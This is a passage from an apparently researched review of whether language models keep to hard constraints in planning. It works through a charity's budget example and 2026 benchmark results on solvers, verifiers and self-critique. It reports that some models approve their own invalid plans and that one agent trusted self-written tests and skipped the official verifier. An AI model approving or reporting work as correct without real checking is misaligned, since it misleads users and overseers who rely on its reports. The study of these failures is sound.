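The full system took about two minutes per problem. If that delay costs 1 pound, the system is worth using under the delegation rule when the loss is at least $c/(u - d)$.

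| Problem set | Correct without solver (%) | Correct with system (%) | Smallest loss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law-exam puzzles) | 35.1 | 57.9 | about 4 pounds |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 90.8 | about 6 pounds |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 73.6 | about 18 pounds |
| ProntoQA | 98.8 | 100.0 | about 83 pounds |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 71.4 | about 123 pounds |

The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance. The router chose correctly on every law-exam puzzle, but the system still got 42 percent of the answers wrong. Fan and colleagues name translation errors as one of the system's main limits.

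Both routers decide which solver to use but not whether to use one. Sadhu and colleagues' router can send a question to the model alone, but it does so based on the question's form rather than the chance of an error.

### Leaving the choice to the model

The most flexible option is to let the model decide whether to call a tool. It can read the whole request, including details no designer foresaw, and start on a plan before deciding. It also has to estimate its own reliability. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 decide, it searched on 32 percent of requests and scored 0.85, the same as without searching.

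Even a model that could estimate $u$ perfectly would need to be given $L$ and $c$. The trustees might email to ask for a plan without mentioning the 200-pound deposit. It therefore makes sense for the charity to set the threshold and for the model, or a program that monitors it, to estimate the risk.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a method that would allow delegation to be decided request by request. Before the model answers, a simple classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate how likely it is to need a tool, and the operator can adjust the threshold for calling one. The charity could set a lower threshold for plans that involve a deposit than for rough drafts.

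## How often models break hard constraints, and how much tools help

To use the delegation rule, the charity needs an estimate of $u$, the chance that an unaided plan is wrong. On planning-competition tasks, the best models now fail about as often as good planners do, but those tasks had no budgets. Several tests from 2026 set numeric limits, and some compare the same models with and without tools.

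### Combinatorial problems with and without code

The most direct comparison is *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, May 2026), which tested twelve models on 329 problems, first without tools and then with a Python sandbox that included SAT and SMT solvers.

The problems come in 39 types. In one, golfers play in groups every week, and no two may play together more than once. In another, the model colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The model must either produce a solution or report that none exists. Although these are puzzles, not plans, they resemble the charity's request because one broken rule makes the whole answer useless.

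A program generates each problem by choosing a type and its parameters, such as the number of golfers and weeks. It encodes the problem for a solver, which has up to an hour to find a solution or show that there is none. If the solver runs out of time, the program drops the problem. Otherwise it writes the problem in English from a template and stores the solver's result. Of the 329 problems, 228 have a solution and 101 have none.

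To check a model's solution, the software adds the proposed values to the original encoding as constraints and runs the solver again. Any valid solution passes, even if it differs from the one the solver found first.

In the tool condition, a model could write and run Python for up to eight rounds, with a limit of one minute per run. The table shows the percentage of problems each model got right.

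| Model | No tools | Tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | +34.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | +21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | +52.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4 | 66.3 | +18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 62.3 | +37.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 | 59.9 | +24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | +1.8 |
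| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0 | 36.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 31.9 | +23.4 |

Each model tried each problem once per condition, so the small changes for the DeepSeek models and GPT-OSS-120B could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking, which probably explains much of its low score without tools.

Some of the gains came without specialized solvers. About half of GPT-5.5's code runs, and 60 percent of Sonnet's, used ordinary loops to try possibilities one by one, like the dozen lines of code that would settle the charity's request.

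The scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. Responses were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.7 without tools reached that limit on 128 problems. Counting the two kinds of failure separately changes the apparent effect of the tools.

| Model | Wrong answers, no tools | Wrong answers, tools | No usable answer, no tools | No usable answer, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
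| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 51 | 59 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59 | 69 | 130 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 64 | 90 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 250 | 95 | 18 | 2 |

Tools mainly helped the three highest-scoring models finish. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, and for Opus it rose. Of GPT-5.5's 51 wrong answers with tools, 44 were solutions that broke at least one rule, and an outside verifier would have caught all 44. A model's final answer therefore still needs checking, even when the model has a solver.

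Tools also made some models cheaper to run. GPT-5.5's average cost per problem fell from 28 to 15 cents and its time from 175 to 91 seconds, because running code replaced long stretches of written reasoning. In the delegation rule, $c$ was negative for GPT-5.5, so on problems like these it should use the tools whatever the stakes. Sonnet's cost, however, rose from 7 to 17 cents.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on an easier set of 266 problems fell from 82.7 to 71.8 percent when it had the sandbox. On the harder set, it gave no usable answer in 118 of its 193 failures with tools, and in 57 of those 118 it used up its eight rounds. All of these failures count towards $d$.

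### Saying that a solution exists and producing one

Suppose the charity asks whether it can attract 130 people. A model might correctly answer "yes" but propose A+B+D, which draws only 125.

Pati and colleagues scored each model's verdict on whether a problem has a solution separately from its full answer. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right verdict on 72.0 percent of the problems but a fully correct answer on only 18.5 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 79.0 and 66.9 percent. They conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one.

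That is true in general, but Sonnet's result is weak evidence for it. Since 69.3 percent of the problems have a solution, a program that always answered "yes" would score almost as well on the verdicts as Sonnet did. Sonnet was right on only 17 percent of the problems without a solution, so it may have been answering "yes" most of the time.

Llama 3.3 had the opposite habit of answering "impossible", which explains its apparent gain from tools. With the sandbox, it got 96 percent of the unsolvable problems right but only 4 percent of the solvable ones. Its overall score was about the same as the 30.7 percent it would have gotten by always answering "impossible".

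For the treasurer, a "yes" is therefore worth very little without a plan to check.

### How many rounds the model gets

Most successful runs with tools took several rounds, in which the model wrote code, found a mistake and tried again. Pati and colleagues used the logs to estimate the effect of lower limits on the number of rounds, counting only the problems each model had finished within each limit.

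| Model | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.4 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |

Halving the allowance from eight rounds to four cost Sonnet 37 points. It also put GPT-5.5 slightly below its score without any tools.

These estimates are pessimistic because the models didn't know about the limit. A model that knew it had four rounds could skip some exploration, or give up on the code and answer from its own reasoning. Even so, a designer who allows only one or two solver calls shouldn't expect the gains in the first table.

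### Selected problems and ordinary ones

Pati and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult, so they kept only problems that at least one of six leading models failed. GPT-5.5's 33 percent error rate on this test is therefore not an estimate of how often it errs on everyday requests.

A filter like this lowers scores even if the models are good. Suppose six models each solve 90 percent of all problems and their errors are independent. On 47 percent of the problems, at least one model will fail. If the researchers keep only those problems, each model's score falls to 79 percent.

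The researchers also chose harder parameters than in their easier set. On the easier set, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6 percent without tools and 91.7 percent with them, while Sonnet went from 75.2 to 89.8 percent. Tools helped much less there, at least for GPT-5.5, because there were fewer errors to fix.

Neither set measures how hard a typical user's request is. The charity's problem has five yes-or-no choices, far fewer than most of these problems. MathConstraint is good evidence that code helps strong models on hard combinatorial problems, but the charity can't use it to set its own $u$.

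### Travel budgets

Travel requests are closer to daily life and have been tested for longer. When TravelPlanner appeared in 2024, its GPT-4-Turbo agent solved 0.6 percent of the requests, as *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes. That model is now several generations old, but people still cite its score as proof that models can't plan.

The set-up also affects how often models break constraints. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on TravelPlanner. The model solved 7.2 percent of the requests as a plain agent that alternated between reasoning and tool calls, and 61.7 percent in the paper's own system. That system turns the request into a list of conditions, checks each one before moving on, and shows the model only the options that still fit the limits.

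The plain agent's score understates how well it kept to budgets. It met all the limits stated in the request, such as the budget, about 62 percent of the time. Its other failures involved rules that TravelPlanner treats as common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from ordinary code that enforced the limits before the model chose, although Jeong and colleagues credit the step-by-step checks. When they disabled the checks, performance fell less on TravelPlanner than on most of their other tasks, because this code had already removed options that were too expensive.

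In *TravelEval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models keep travel plans within budget. Their benchmark has 1,150 requests for trips in ten Chinese cities, and its software simulates each itinerary, including road distances and queues. They tested seven models without tools, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model kept more than 40 percent of its plans within budget. GPT-4o reached 38 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, reached 31 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step or revise their drafts did not consistently improve the results.

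A conventional program written to respect the budget succeeded 92 percent of the time. A second program, which could overspend moderately for better sights, succeeded 63 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent with tools, which stayed within budget on 57 percent of the requests. The agent used Claude 4.6 and the earlier test used Claude 4.5, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement. Tools may have helped by letting the model do the sums properly, by letting it look up the prices it needed to stay within budget, or both.

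The easy requests contain only the essentials, the medium ones add one or two preferences, and the hard ones add three or four.

| Requests | Within budget, Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|
| Easy | 65 |
| Medium | 81 |
| Hard | 28 |

The agent met the budget most often on the medium requests, so more conditions did not always mean more overspending. Its drop on the hard requests is partly due to tight budgets, which were set deliberately in about 30 percent of the independent hard requests. Even if the agent's sample had the same share and it failed every one of those, it would have met the budget on only 40 percent of the rest, so the extra preferences seem to matter too.

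More recent agents handle budgets much better. In July 2026, Qi and colleagues tested 15 agents that could search for flights, hotels, attractions and cars in a synthetic database. On the 533 requests that had a solution, GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct itinerary 46.2 percent of the time. The next best model, Kimi K2.5, did so 17.1 percent of the time, and the median was 6.6 percent.

GPT-5.6 passed the budget check, and all but one of the other checks, on at least 86.7 percent of the requests to which each applied. The exception was the check for needs that the traveller hadn't stated. For example, if a request mentions a disabled traveller, the benchmark requires certain facilities. GPT-5.6 missed at least one unstated need on 53.7 percent of the requests that had any.

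For the strongest agent in this test, the main difficulty had shifted from obeying the limits to identifying them, and a solver would not fix that by itself. The benchmark's list of required facilities is also a matter of judgement, and a real traveller might not have needed all of them.

Weaker models still lose track of the budget. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) suggests that as search results pile up, a model gives less and less attention to the limit it read at the start. The paper's system uses a small program to keep a running total and block any booking that would exceed the budget, while several copies of the model plan different days in parallel. With a specially trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, the system solved 52.65 percent of TravelPlanner's test requests. That was 8.7 percentage points more than a version that planned the days in order with the same model, training and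 tools.

A running total prevents overspending but doesn't find the best plan. Like the attendees-per-pound method, it would let the charity settle for A+B+D.

### Power grids and satellites

In engineering problems, the constraints also depend on each other. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, asked models to set the generators and voltages of a power grid to meet demand at the lowest cost. Some constraints are simple ranges, such as a generator's maximum output. Others are equations requiring the power flowing into each point of the grid to match the power flowing out. Changing the voltage at one point alters the flow along every line connected to that point.

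All the models, regardless of size or whether they wrote out long reasoning, satisfied about 55 to 60 percent of the individual constraints. An average like this is misleading when every constraint is hard. On a grid with 14 points, for example, an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model met every generator limit and 98.7 percent of the voltage limits, but satisfied the flow equations at only 7.5 percent of the points. It had learned to pick plausible numbers without solving the problem, and a grid operator couldn't use the resulting plan.

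Bernier and colleagues tested only open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and none of them had tools. The result is weak evidence about the strongest models. Existing solvers are designed for numerical equations of this kind.

*AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents tools. One task is to divide antenna time on NASA's Deep Space Network among space missions. On a measure of unmet requests, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, six agents scored between 0.53 and 0.59 in January 2026. Simple rules of thumb had scored almost 0.9, and a specialized optimizer had scored 0.30. The agents had two hours per case, while the optimizer had about 20.

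AstroAgentBench, a revised version released in October 2026, tested newer models on seven families of tasks. The agents wrote their own planning code and could run an official verifier as often as they liked. Agents based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 produced valid plans in all 35 cases. The best agents beat the reference solvers in four of the seven families but still trailed in stereo imaging and regional coverage. The reference solvers were not tuned to find the best possible plans, so these results don't show that agents outperform specialized optimization.

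In one logged run, the verifier rejected a plan because it required a satellite to tilt by 30.041 degrees, over the limit of 30. The agent's model of the orbits was slightly off, and after correcting it, the agent submitted a valid plan. In another run, an agent relied on tests it had written itself, which found no problems, but the official verifier then gave its plan a score of zero.

Across all five agents, 12.6 percent of runs ended with an invalid plan even though a verifier was available. Claude Opus 4.6 did not call the verifier in any of the five regional-coverage cases. The software around the model could have prevented this by running the verifier automatically before accepting a plan.

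### Why the planning-competition scores look better

Corrêa and colleagues' results disagree with the competition results less than they seem to. Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outscored the best planner on their tasks, but it still failed about a third of them.

The tests also measure different things.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition tasks | Complete formal files | Any valid plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68%, no tools |
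| MathConstraint | A precise description in English | A valid solution, or a correct "impossible" | GPT-5.5, 67% without tools, 81% with |
| TravelEval | A traveller's request | Total cost within budget | GPT-4o, 38% without tools; Claude Code, 57% |
| TREK | A traveller's request and search tools | Every stated and unstated need met | GPT-5.6, 46% |
| AstroAgentBench | Case files, a coding environment and a verifier | A valid plan | GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, 100% |

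The input format is probably the biggest difference between the competition tasks and the travel tasks. GPT-5.6 struggled most with unstated needs in the travel requests, which can't arise when a PDDL file states every condition. The travel agents also had to find flights and prices before they could plan, so they could make mistakes in the search as well as in the planning.

The competition tasks also left out numeric limits and optimization. In Blocksworld, a model can check whether a move is legal by looking at the current stacks, but whether a choice fits a budget depends on what all the other choices cost.

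Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found evidence that planning draws on two separate abilities. They gave small open models 1,040 questions of eight kinds and looked for the statistical model that best explained which answers were right. In the best one, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

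Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulty on each, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The first ability is working out what a single action does, which for the charity means noticing that D still fits after A and B. The second is seeing which situations are reachable, which for the charity means noticing that 130 attendees are impossible once A is in the plan.

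Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, the chance of a correct answer is 0.285. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. If this also holds for stronger models, they should do well on tasks that a simple procedure can solve, such as Spanner, and worse on tasks where an early choice can rule out success without any obvious sign. This is still a guess, because the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters.

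Model strength explains some of the remaining differences. The power-grid study used small models, and TravelEval used mostly models from 2024 and 2025. But model strength doesn't explain all of them, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68 percent of the competition tasks but only 52 percent of the MathConstraint problems without tools. None of these tests includes the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models, so they probably overstate how often the strongest current models break hard constraints.

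### A test that would settle it

A better test would start with about 1,000 real user requests, unfiltered by difficulty, each with at least one hard constraint. The researchers would need to use a solver to check whether each request can be satisfied, and they should keep the impossible ones in whatever proportion they occur.

Each request would come in three versions: the user's message with the facts left to look up, the same message with all the prices and times included, and a formal file. Comparing error rates on the first two would show how many errors come from gathering information, and comparing the last two would show how many come from reading ordinary language.

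The newest models would then answer every version in four ways: alone, with a verifier checking their plans, with free use of a sandbox, and with a fixed procedure that sends the problem to a solver. All four would need the same generous limits on time and length, so that unfinished answers aren't mistaken for bad planning. The results should list wrong plans separately from missing ones, because only wrong plans can mislead a user.

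With 1,000 requests, an observed error rate of 2 percent would mean a true rate of roughly 1 to 3 percent, which is precise enough to compare with the charity's 3.5 percent threshold for plans that put the deposit at risk. If the newest models working alone had an error rate of 2 percent on the users' own messages, the charity could let them plan unaided even when the deposit is at risk. If their error rate was 10 percent but a verifier reduced it to 2 percent, the charity would need a verifier but not a solver. The case for a solver would be strongest if many requests still had no valid plan after several rounds of checking, or if the accepted plans were much worse than the best available.

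## Can models check their own plans and recognize impossible requests?

If a model could reliably check its own plans, the charity would not need to write a verifier. Checking a plan takes less work than finding one, but Kambhampati's group doubts that this makes checking easier for a model that merely retrieves likely text. Researchers on both sides have tested this with self-critique, in which a model judges and revises its own plan without an outside check.

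### Self-critique with GPT-4

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on four sets of 100 problems: the Game of 24, graph colouring (where no two connected points may share a colour), Blocksworld, and Blocksworld with misleading names. GPT-4 proposed a solution to each problem, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again with the critique included in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

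For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's judgement with a sound verifier that reported the first error. They also tried sending the original prompt up to 15 times without feedback, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier with feedback | Verifier, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
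| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered three of the four scores, while the verifier raised all of them. Repeated attempts kept most of the verifier's gain and used fewer tokens because the prompt didn't grow with each round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. That seems too strong for Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60 percent when the verifier only marked the plan as wrong and 87 percent when it identified the first error.

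The repeated attempts also show that GPT-4 tended to fail on the same problems each time. If every attempt at a Blocksworld problem had an independent 40 percent chance of success, 15 attempts would almost always be enough to solve it, but GPT-4 solved only 68 percent of the problems in 15 attempts.

A critic can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, and GPT-4 did both.

| Problems | Wrong solutions accepted (%) | Correct solutions rejected (%) |
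|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 0.5 | 97.1 |

The low figures for graph colouring and the renamed blocks don't reflect good judgement. GPT-4 rejected 470 of the 500 colourings it checked, including nearly all the correct ones, and its critiques mentioned connections that weren't in the graph. The loop therefore discarded good answers and often ended on a worse one.

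### Why a loop makes a weak critic worse

Accepting 18.6 percent of invalid Blocksworld plans may sound tolerable. But the loop stops at the first approval, so on a problem that the model can't solve, the critic gets up to 15 chances to make that mistake. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.186)^{15} \approx 0.95$$

This may explain a result from the group's first experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) ran the same kind of loop on 100 Blocksworld problems. It ended with 55 valid plans and 45 invalid ones, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 (84 percent). That rate overstates how often GPT-4 misjudged a single plan, because plans it rejected usually didn't become final. But the final plans are what matter to a user, and 41 percent of those GPT-4 approved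 were invalid.

### Checking one action at a time

In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported much better results. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The planning prompt contained 16 solved examples in PDDL. The critique prompt contained the domain's rules and told the model to do three things for every action in the plan:

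1. Copy the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Decide whether the current state meets them.
3. Apply the action and write out the new state.

The model then had to conclude that the plan was correct, was wrong, or missed the goal. If it did not approve the plan, that plan and its critique went into the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds. In one logged run, the model rejected a plan at its ninth step, which called for picking up a block with another block on top of it.

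The table shows the percentage of final plans that were valid. In the last column, VAL took over the critic's job.

| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Mini-Grid (a robot finding keys) | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
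| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

A majority vote of five critiques raised the first score to 89.3 percent, close to the result with VAL. Self-critique also raised GPT-4o's score on the smaller Blocksworld problems from 42.8 to 64.2 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0 to 89.5 percent.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that self-critique helped on ordinary Blocksworld, and DeepMind didn't test the Game of 24 or graph colouring. Their results conflict most clearly on the renamed blocks, where, with self-critique, GPT-4 fell from 4 percent to zero and Gemini rose from 22 to 35 percent.

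The prompt seems to explain more of the difference than the model does. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini the earlier group's templates, self-critique raised its score only from 18.5 to 19.2 percent in ordinary language and from 40.3 to 47.3 percent in PDDL. They also simplified their own critique prompt in stages, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Critique prompt | Before critique (%) | After ten rounds (%) |
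|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| No domain rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| No domain rules or three-step procedure | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Only a request to reason step by step | 56.1 | 57.5 |

Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the prompt no longer made the model go through every action. For the charity, this suggests asking the model to write out each sum instead of asking whether the plan looks right.

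A user can't tell from a success rate which plans are wrong. Bohnet and colleagues report that the critic's most frequent error was approving an invalid plan. With voting, about 11 percent of the final plans on the smaller Blocksworld problems were still invalid, and the model had probably approved most of them. With VAL as the critic, 8.5 percent failed, but VAL identified every failure.

Bohnet and colleagues argue that a perfect verifier is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest. This is a fair reason to want self-critique, but their best prompt includes every action's preconditions and effects, which is most of what VAL needs. Their method therefore works best on the tasks for which an outside verifier is easiest to provide.

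### Agents that test their own work

Newer agents can also run programs to check their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that type commands to complete computing tasks, such as finishing a proof or setting up a database connection. The results show how well current models choose their own tests, although the tasks aren't planning requests.

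The researchers used three language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began checking it.

The agents checked their first solution in 99.5 percent of runs. On average, they detected 61 percent of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of those they detected. When an agent's checks found no error, the solution was correct only 52 percent of the time.

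| Agent's model | Wrong solutions detected (%) | Correct when checks found no error (%) | Detected errors repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.8 | 62.8 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors than the small Qwen model did, perhaps because their remaining errors were subtler, but they were much better at repairs. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 49 percent at the first complete solution to 79 percent at the end, so its self-checks were useful even though passing one was only weak evidence that a solution was correct.

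How much a pass is worth depends on the quality of the first attempts as well as on the checks. Let $p$ be the share of first attempts that are correct, $a$ the share of correct ones that pass and $f$ the share of wrong ones that pass. The share of passed solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

For GPT-5.5, $p$ is 0.49, $a$ is 0.92 and $f$ is about 0.50, so about 64 percent of the plans it approves are right. If its first attempts were right 90 percent of the time and its checks stayed the same, that share would rise to about 94 percent. The other 6 percent would still exceed the charity's 3.5 percent threshold when the deposit is at stake. To get below the threshold, the model would also have to catch about 70 percent of its wrong plans.

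These agents had real evidence from compilers and program output, so their main difficulty was deciding what to test. Suppose the charity wants 130 attendees and an agent proposes A+D+E. If the agent's script checks only the money and the attendees, it would count 950 pounds and 130 people and pass the plan, missing that it takes 11 hours. A verifier written in advance can have the same gap, but someone can fix it once for every later request.

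Training can also improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues had GLM-5.2 continue from a smaller model's first solutions, checking and repairing them, and then trained the smaller model on those continuations. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 46 to 63 percent. In the three models they trained this way, part of the gain came from better first solutions.

### When no plan exists

An unreliable critic is especially risky when a request is impossible. Every plan for 135 attendees is invalid, so a sound verifier will reject them all, but a model that keeps proposing and judging its own plans may eventually approve one. To avoid this, the model must recognize that it should stop.

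*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested whether models can check their own plans and recognize impossible requests. The researchers described 50 tasks in ordinary language and used a hidden PDDL version of each to check every action. Ten of the tasks were impossible, including a delivery task in which they had removed the only truck in the destination city. The instructions told the models how to declare a task unsolvable.

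The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are far from the strongest models available in October 2026. They avoided models trained for long reasoning because they wanted to test prompting methods designed for models without that training.

GPT-4o did best at planning ahead, solving 77.5 percent of the 40 solvable tasks when prompted to think step by step. It also did best when the models acted one move at a time, but solved only 40 percent. Acting this way need not be harder, since an agent can make a complete plan first and then carry it out. But the agents inspected the current state before only 7.3 percent of their actions, and a strict rule ended the run after one impossible action. Agents would do better if they could recover from such mistakes.

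Having the same model review each action before the agent took it didn't help. GPT-4o's score fell from 40 to 35 percent, and more runs ended because the agent reached its step limit.

The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs, or 9 percent. Of the 22 successes when planning ahead, 13 came from a single task, in which a robot had no gripper that could pick anything up. The models wrongly called a task impossible in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, so 32 of their 33 claims of impossibility were correct.

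### Stronger models and the opposite mistake

Models trained to reason do better, but not consistently. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that o1-preview recognized 27 percent of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools was right on only 17 percent of MathConstraint's unsolvable problems.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B on matching problems. A stable matching pairs up two groups so that no two people would both rather be with each other than with their partners. A stricter version also rules out two people who would be just as happy with each other as with their partners. If two volunteers and two team leaders have no preferences, no matching meets the stricter rule. Fast algorithms can determine whether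 a matching that meets it exists for any set of preferences.

GPT-5.2 recognized impossible cases well in problems with 10 participants, but with 30 it did no better than the other models. Telling the models that they could answer "no solution" helped them catch more impossible cases, but it also led them to reject solvable ones. Simply telling a model to report impossible requests may therefore replace one error with the other.

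The newest results come from *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning requests in Bangla. GPT-6 Luna's plan accuracy fell from 96 percent on easy requests to 69 percent on hard ones, while its detection rate for impossible requests changed less. When Qwen3.5-27B answered without extended thinking, its plan accuracy fell from 37 to 7 percent, but its detection rate rose from 54 to 67 percent. Recognizing impossible requests and constructing plans therefore seem to be partly separate skills. However, Qwen's detection rate could also have risen because it called more of the hard requests impossible, whether or not they were.

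### Why a plan checker isn't enough

A plan checker such as VAL checks only the plan it receives, so ten rejections are evidence that a request is impossible, but not proof. Suppose the model finds a valid plan within ten rounds for 90 percent of the requests that have one. If a third of all requests are impossible, ten failures mean an 83 percent chance that no plan exists. If only one request in 20 is impossible, the chance is 34 percent. Repeated failure is a good reason to call a solver, but not to tell the user that the request can't be met.

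A plan checker also can't correct a model that wrongly claims a problem is impossible, because there is no plan to check. When Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B feedback on their errors, the feedback barely helped on the two-sided matching problems, because both models tended to claim from the first round that no solution existed.

A complete solver reports that no plan exists only after ruling out every possibility, but code that a model writes on the spot may report this without a complete search. In the same study, writing code helped a good deal on small matching problems, where the models could try every matching. With 50 participants, their programs often ran past the 20-minute limit, and some reported that solvable problems were impossible.

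A solver can sometimes prove that a request is impossible without trying every plan, by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no action can change. In the delivery task, trucks can't leave their own cities, so a city that starts without a truck will never have one. A package can then reach the city's airport but no address beyond it. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a checker, itself proved correct, for claims that a problem with timed, overlapping actions has no valid plan. A model could also propose an invariant, which would give a program something to check even when no plan exists.

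A solver can also help the user change an impossible request, as the unsatisfiable core did for the trustees. The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) goes further and lists the smallest sets of goals the user could give up to make the task solvable.

### A test with paired requests

A good test could use pairs of requests that differ in only one number, such as a target of 130 attendees versus 135. A solver would confirm that the first request has a valid plan and the second doesn't. A model would get credit for a pair only if it produced a valid plan for the first and recognized that the second was impossible, so always answering "yes" or always "no" would score zero.

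The test should also require the model to give the right reason for refusing. Qi and colleagues do this in their travel benchmark, where 267 of the 800 requests are impossible. The cause may be a hotel that doesn't exist, a missing flight or a budget below the cheapest possible trip. A refusal that doesn't name the cause gets a lower score.

An experiment could settle whether the check must come from outside the model. The newest models would check their own wrong plans in a fresh conversation, using DeepMind's action-by-action method, and a sound verifier would check the same plans. The experiment would need many requests, because a model that errs on 2 percent of solvable requests would produce only 200 wrong plans in 10,000. That is just enough to measure a 10 percent rate of wrong approvals to within about four percentage points.

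Even if impossible requests are rare, they alone could put the model over the 3.5 percent threshold. Suppose one in 20 of the charity's requests is impossible and the model misses 91 percent of those, as the older models did in the October study. It would then return an invalid plan for about 4.6 percent of all requests, even if it made no mistakes on the solvable ones.

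## Does the solver receive the problem the user posed?

Suppose a model translates the charity's request but leaves out the limit of 10 volunteer hours. The solver may return A+D+E, with 130 attendees for 950 pounds, and mark it as optimal. That plan takes 11 hours, so the charity can't carry it out, but it is still an optimal plan for the problem the solver received.

This kind of error is hard to notice. The program runs normally, and 130 is also the correct number of people the charity can attract, since B+C+D draws the same number. Anyone who checked only the attendance figure would think the translation was correct. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem in delivery routing, where a program can match the known best cost without the rule that stops a route from splitting into separate loops.

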